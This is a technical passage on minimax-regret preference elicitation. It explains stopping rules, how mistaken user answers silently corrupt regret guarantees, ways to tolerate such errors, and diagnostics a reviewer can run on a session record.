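The system can't stop at the first point, because the true regret is known only in a simulation. In the running example, with actual rewards of 5, 4 and 1, the initial mixture has a true regret of 4.5 and a certified regret of 22.5. After the first answer, these fall to 1.5 and 7.5. After the second, certified regret falls to 6.75 but true regret rises to 2.25. Both answers were correct, but the policy with the best guarantee now takes B more often, which is slightly worse for this user.

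A designer who mainly wants a good policy can run simulations to find how many questions are usually enough, then stop at that number. The user still gets a certified regret, though it may be much higher than the true regret.

Checking the stopping rule also takes computing time. Under the largest-gap rule, the system needs minimax regret only to decide when to stop, so Regan and Boutilier suggest computing it after every k questions. With k = 5, the system could ask up to four unnecessary questions.

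### Guarantees before and after questioning

Certified regret is available whenever the user quits, but it doesn't indicate in advance how long the session will take. A limit on the number of questions bounds the session's length from the start, without certifying the regret if the user quits early. The heart transplant study combines the two kinds of guarantee by switching from cutting planes to sieving.

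For bound queries, the largest-gap rule puts a limit on the number of questions in advance. With 50 rewards, intervals of equal width w and a discount factor of 0.95, minimax regret is at most 20w. Asking seven questions about each reward divides that bound by 128, so 350 questions are certain to bring it below 1% of its starting value. The current-solution rule needed far fewer questions on average, but that average doesn't rule out an unusually long session.

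A system could use the current-solution rule for the first 100 questions and then switch to the largest-gap rule if regret is still too high. A session would need at most 450 questions to meet the 1% target, and most would probably end before the switch.

### How much one wrong answer can cost

All these guarantees assume that the user's actual rewards are in the reward set. A wrong answer removes them, and later answers can't restore them because each answer can only shrink the set. Even if each answer has only a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a session of 60 questions has a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

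Some errors are almost harmless. Suppose r(A) is really 3.9 and r(B) is 3, and the user says that A is at least 4. The set no longer contains the actual rewards, but if the other answers are right, it still contains the same rewards with r(A) raised to 4. A change of 0.1 in r(A) can change the difference between two policies' values by at most 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the actual loss can exceed the certified regret by at most 0.9. In this example, the system will end up choosing A, which is the better action, so the user loses nothing.

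Suppose r(A) is really 1 and r(B) is 5, and the user gives the same answer by mistake. If the tolerance is 10 and the policy must be deterministic, the system stops at once and picks A, with a certified regret of 9. The actual loss is 9 × (5 − 1) = 36. If the user also says r(A) is at least 6, the certified regret falls to zero, but the actual loss is still 36.

With a tolerance of zero, randomisation allowed and no further mistakes, the session could continue as follows under the current-solution rule.

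| Latest answer | r(A) | r(B) | Probability of A | Certified regret | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | [0, 8] | [3, 5] | 1/2 | 22.5 | 18 |
| A is at least 4 (wrong) | [4, 8] | [3, 5] | 5/6 | 7.5 | 30 |
| A is below 6 | [4, 6] | [3, 5] | 3/4 | 6.75 | 27 |
| A is below 5 | [4, 5] | [3, 5] | 2/3 | 6 | 24 |
| B is at least 4 | [4, 5] | [4, 5] | 1/2 | 4.5 | 18 |
| A is below 4.5 | [4, 4.5] | [4, 5] | 1/3 | 3 | 12 |
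| B is at least 4.5 | [4, 4.5] | [4.5, 5] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer cuts certified regret by two thirds and raises the actual loss from 18 to 30. The later answers lead the system to B, even though its interval for r(A) is still wrong. A strict tolerance helped here because it kept the session going, but it would not have helped if r(B) had been 3.5. The system would then have settled on A, at a loss of 22.5.

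### Why the certificate gives no warning

A contradiction between answers would reveal the mistake, but the system never asks a question that could produce one. Every bound query uses a number inside the current interval, so either answer leaves some rewards in the set. For example, once the user has said that A is at least 4, the system never asks whether A is at least 2, because the first answer already implies it.

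The same is true when users compare options. *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) gives the example of a user choosing a sandwich who puts a weight of 0.9 on flavour and 0.1 on price. This user should prefer duck to fish but says the opposite by mistake. The system then rules out any weight on flavour above two thirds, and no later answer can restore the true value. The usual rule for choosing questions asks the user to compare the current recommendation with its worst rival. Under this rule some weights always remain possible, so the system never detects the error, and the regret it computes keeps falling even though the real loss can grow.

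### Leaving room for errors

The simplest remedy is to give every answer a margin around the query point, like the one Regan considered for "I don't know". With a margin of 0.5, a yes to "is r(A) at least 4?" raises the lower limit only to 3.5, and minimax regret falls to 10.4 instead of 7.5. The margin also prevents the intervals from becoming narrower than 1. If A and B have the same interval of that width, regret cannot fall below 4.5, so further queries may never meet a stricter tolerance. A margin of 0.5 keeps the true reward inside the interval for the user whose reward for A is 3.9, but not for the one whose reward is 1.

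For comparisons, the equivalent is to relax each constraint by an error δ, so if the user prefers x to y, the system concludes only that x is worth at least as much as y, minus δ. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* shows how these errors add up. Sieving discards outcomes by combining several comparisons, each of which contributes an error. If the weights on the comparisons sum to at most B, a discarded outcome can exceed the kept outcome's value by up to Bδ plus the method's ordinary tolerance. With B = 5 and δ = 0.05, Bδ is 0.25 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. Limiting B limits this loss, but the system can then discard fewer outcomes and has to ask more questions. Under noise, the paper's algorithm had 30% less error than a rival.

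*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) instead sets a budget for the total error across all answers, which allows one large mistake or many small ones. The value the method can guarantee falls as the budget grows.

A third version limits the number of wrong answers but not their size. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) allows a fixed share of the comparisons to be wrong, and batch cutting does the same within each batch. For bound queries, if at most one answer may be wrong, the lower limit on r(A) is the second-highest number to which the user has said yes. The mistaken "at least 4" would have no effect until a second yes confirmed it. This protects against large errors but requires extra questions for confirmation and more computation. If two of 60 answers may be wrong, there are 1,770 pairs to consider, and leaving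 out each pair can produce a different reward set.

### Repeating questions and choosing easier ones

A system can also ask the same question three times and accept the majority answer. Park and Collins assume in their simulations that people are more likely to reverse a preference when the two rewards are close. The table uses their error rates for single answers, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. The last column assumes that the three answers are independent.

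| Difference in reward | One answer wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 24% | 14.5% |
| 0.04 | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.08 | 0.23% | 0.002% |

Repetition helps least with the closest choices, where mistakes are most common but do the least harm. It seems more sensible to repeat only the questions whose answers support a large part of the guarantee. Asking a third time only when the first two answers disagree also saves effort, averaging 2.4 questions at a 24% error rate. But real answers are not independent. People remember what they said, and someone who misunderstood the question or dislikes gambles will probably make the same mistake again.

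Asking easier questions reduces errors without the need to repeat questions. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot whose only information is that its user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half leads it to compare 4.9 with 5.1, which no user can tell apart. Their measure of information gain subtracts the user's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. If the robot assigns both answers equal probability, a user who is always right provides one bit, a user with a 24% error rate provides 0.2 bits, and a user who guesses provides none.

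Regret-based comparisons already seem fairly easy to answer because they tend to pair policies with very different values, an advantage that midpoint bound queries lack. In two simulated experiments in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), users had average probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96 of answering such comparisons correctly.

### Giving each answer a weight

In the methods so far, the system still removes rewards from the set for good. Adam and Destercke instead attach a confidence to each answer. With a confidence of 0.7, rewards that contradict the answer keep a possibility of 0.3. The system then averages max regret over the narrower and wider sets. After "A is at least 4" in the running example, the policy that takes A with probability 5/6 has a max regret of 7.5 if the answer is right and 37.5 if the system ignores it. The average is

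0.7 · 7.5 + 0.3 · 37.5 = 16.5.

Because the rejected rewards still count, later questions can concern them and reveal a contradiction. Adam and Destercke tested this on 30 options with scores between 0 and 1. Simulated users answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, so about 15% of answers were wrong. The standard method lost 0.105 on average, and the version with a confidence of 0.7 lost 0.044. The latter stopped as soon as it detected a contradiction, sometimes by the third question. Lower confidence makes regret fall more slowly, so a user who makes no mistakes has to answer more questions. The weighted figure is also no longer an upper bound once an answer is wrong. In the example it is 16.5, while the user whose reward for A is 1 loses 30.

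Once a contradiction appears, the system has to decide which answers to distrust. Adam and Destercke (2023) compared several ways of doing this in *Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion*. The standard method lost 0.125 and the confidence-weighted method lost 0.037. A naive correction of the answers lost 0.233, which is worse than leaving the mistakes in.

The system can go further and assign each reward function a probability. Suppose r(B) is 5, r(A) is equally likely to be 1 or 6, and 85% of the user's answers are correct. After the user says that A is at least 4, the probability that r(A) is 6 rises to 85%. Picking A then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 36 = 5.4, compared with 0.85 × 9 = 7.65 for B, so the system picks A. If the user then says that A is below 2, the two possibilities are equally likely again. Later answers can therefore offset a wrong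 one, but the guarantee now applies only to the average loss, and it depends on the assumed probabilities and error rate.

A wrong estimate of the error rate may do little damage. Vayanos and colleagues choose questions by minimax regret while allowing for inconsistent answers. In simulations based on real data, worst-case regret increased only mildly when the noise in the answers differed from the level they had assumed.

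### Learning from an unreliable tutor

Weng and colleagues deal with wrong answers in reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trying actions and doesn't know the transition probabilities. As in interactive value iteration, rewards come in ordered levels, and a tutor compares lists of counts. If the lists are v and v′ and the level values are r, the tutor prefers v with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−c · (v − v′) · r)).

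The constant c measures how reliable the tutor is. At zero the answers are random, and as c grows they approach perfect accuracy. For each comparison, the system does the following:

1. It finds the level values that best explain all the tutor's answers so far.
2. It draws many random samples from those answers, with repetition, and fits the values again for each sample. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for each level.
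3. It calculates the highest and lowest probability that v is better, given those intervals.
4. If both probabilities are on the same side of one half, it uses its own prediction. Otherwise it asks the tutor and adds the answer to the data.

A single mistake has little effect here, because many other answers outweigh it. On random MDPs with 100 to 500 states, the system consulted the tutor for roughly 8% to 20% of comparisons, and the average loss was below 1% compared with learning from the true rewards.

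These results don't show how many errors the method can tolerate, because Weng and colleagues don't report how often the simulated tutor was wrong. The method also asks more questions than a person would answer. Each run had 100,000 steps with at least one comparison per step, so even 8% means at least 8,000 questions. A slow but automatic evaluator might answer that many.

### Confusing reward with long-term value

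A user who answers every question carefully and consistently can still mislead the system by reporting a state's long-term value as its immediate reward. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method doesn't address this confusion.

Consider a preparation state with no reward of its own, where the decision maker can wait or finish the task for a single reward of 10 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the state is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the user reports this value as the state's immediate reward, the planner calculates that finishing is worth 9 + 9 = 18, while waiting forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. It therefore waits forever, and the user never gets the reward of 10.

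Margins for small errors don't help, and repeating the question only gets the same wrong answer. The question has to change, for example to a comparison of whole policies or trajectories. A bound query could also state that everything after the current step will be the same whichever option the user picks.

### Rewards that leave something out

The reward model may also lack something the user cares about. In simulations with ten relevant outcomes, Park and Collins found that leaving some out sharply increased errors in predicting preferences, while adding irrelevant ones increased them only modestly. They recommend including any feature that is moderately likely to matter, but not every available measurement.

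The risk is greatest when a few shared parameters determine the whole reward. With a separate reward for every state–action pair, a user can account for an unlisted concern, such as embarrassment, when answering about each situation. Even then, the model can't represent anything the state doesn't record, such as how many prompts the user has already had that day.

The model of the user can also have the wrong form. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* gives an example of someone who follows cumulative prospect theory, distorting probabilities and treating gains and losses differently. A system that assumes expected utility, as the standard gamble does, can exclude that person's true preferences even if they answer honestly.

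Contradictions may reveal a wrong model, but often only after many questions. In their 2023 tests, Adam and Destercke used a model with few or no interactions between criteria for users whose preferences could include complex interactions. Their method detected an inconsistency in 8% of cases after five answers, 30% after ten and 40% after 15. They attribute the remaining cases to users for whom the interactions made no difference. But because most detections came after the fifth answer, a short session without contradictions is weak evidence that the model is right.

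### Signs of trouble

A reviewer with a record of the session can look for problems without knowing the user's actual rewards:

- **Later answers all point back to one earlier answer.** In the table above, the user says that A is at least 4 and then below 6, 5 and 4.5. If all values from 4 to 8 were equally likely, three such answers in a row would have a probability of one in eight, and five in a row about 3%. The reward may be close to 4, or the first answer may be wrong.
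- **The guarantee depends on a single answer.** The reviewer can delete each answer in turn and recompute the regret, a form of the sensitivity analysis that Regan and Boutilier proposed for noisy answers. Deleting "A is at least 4" straight after the user gives it raises regret from 7.5 to 22.5. At the end of the table, deleting it changes nothing, because B is at least as good as A either way.
- **The session contains no check questions.** If the system never asked about anything it considered settled, the absence of contradictions means nothing.
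- **The learned rewards predict new answers badly.** In the heart transplant study, most misses were close calls, and allowing a margin of 0.1 in the value of an option raised the share of matching answers from 75.8% to 91.2%. Misses on options with very different values would be more worrying.
- **The policy lingers in preparatory states.** This suggests that the user reported long-term value as immediate reward.
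- **The user's explanations mention something the model doesn't contain.** Asking for a short reason after some of the answers is a cheap way to find missing features.
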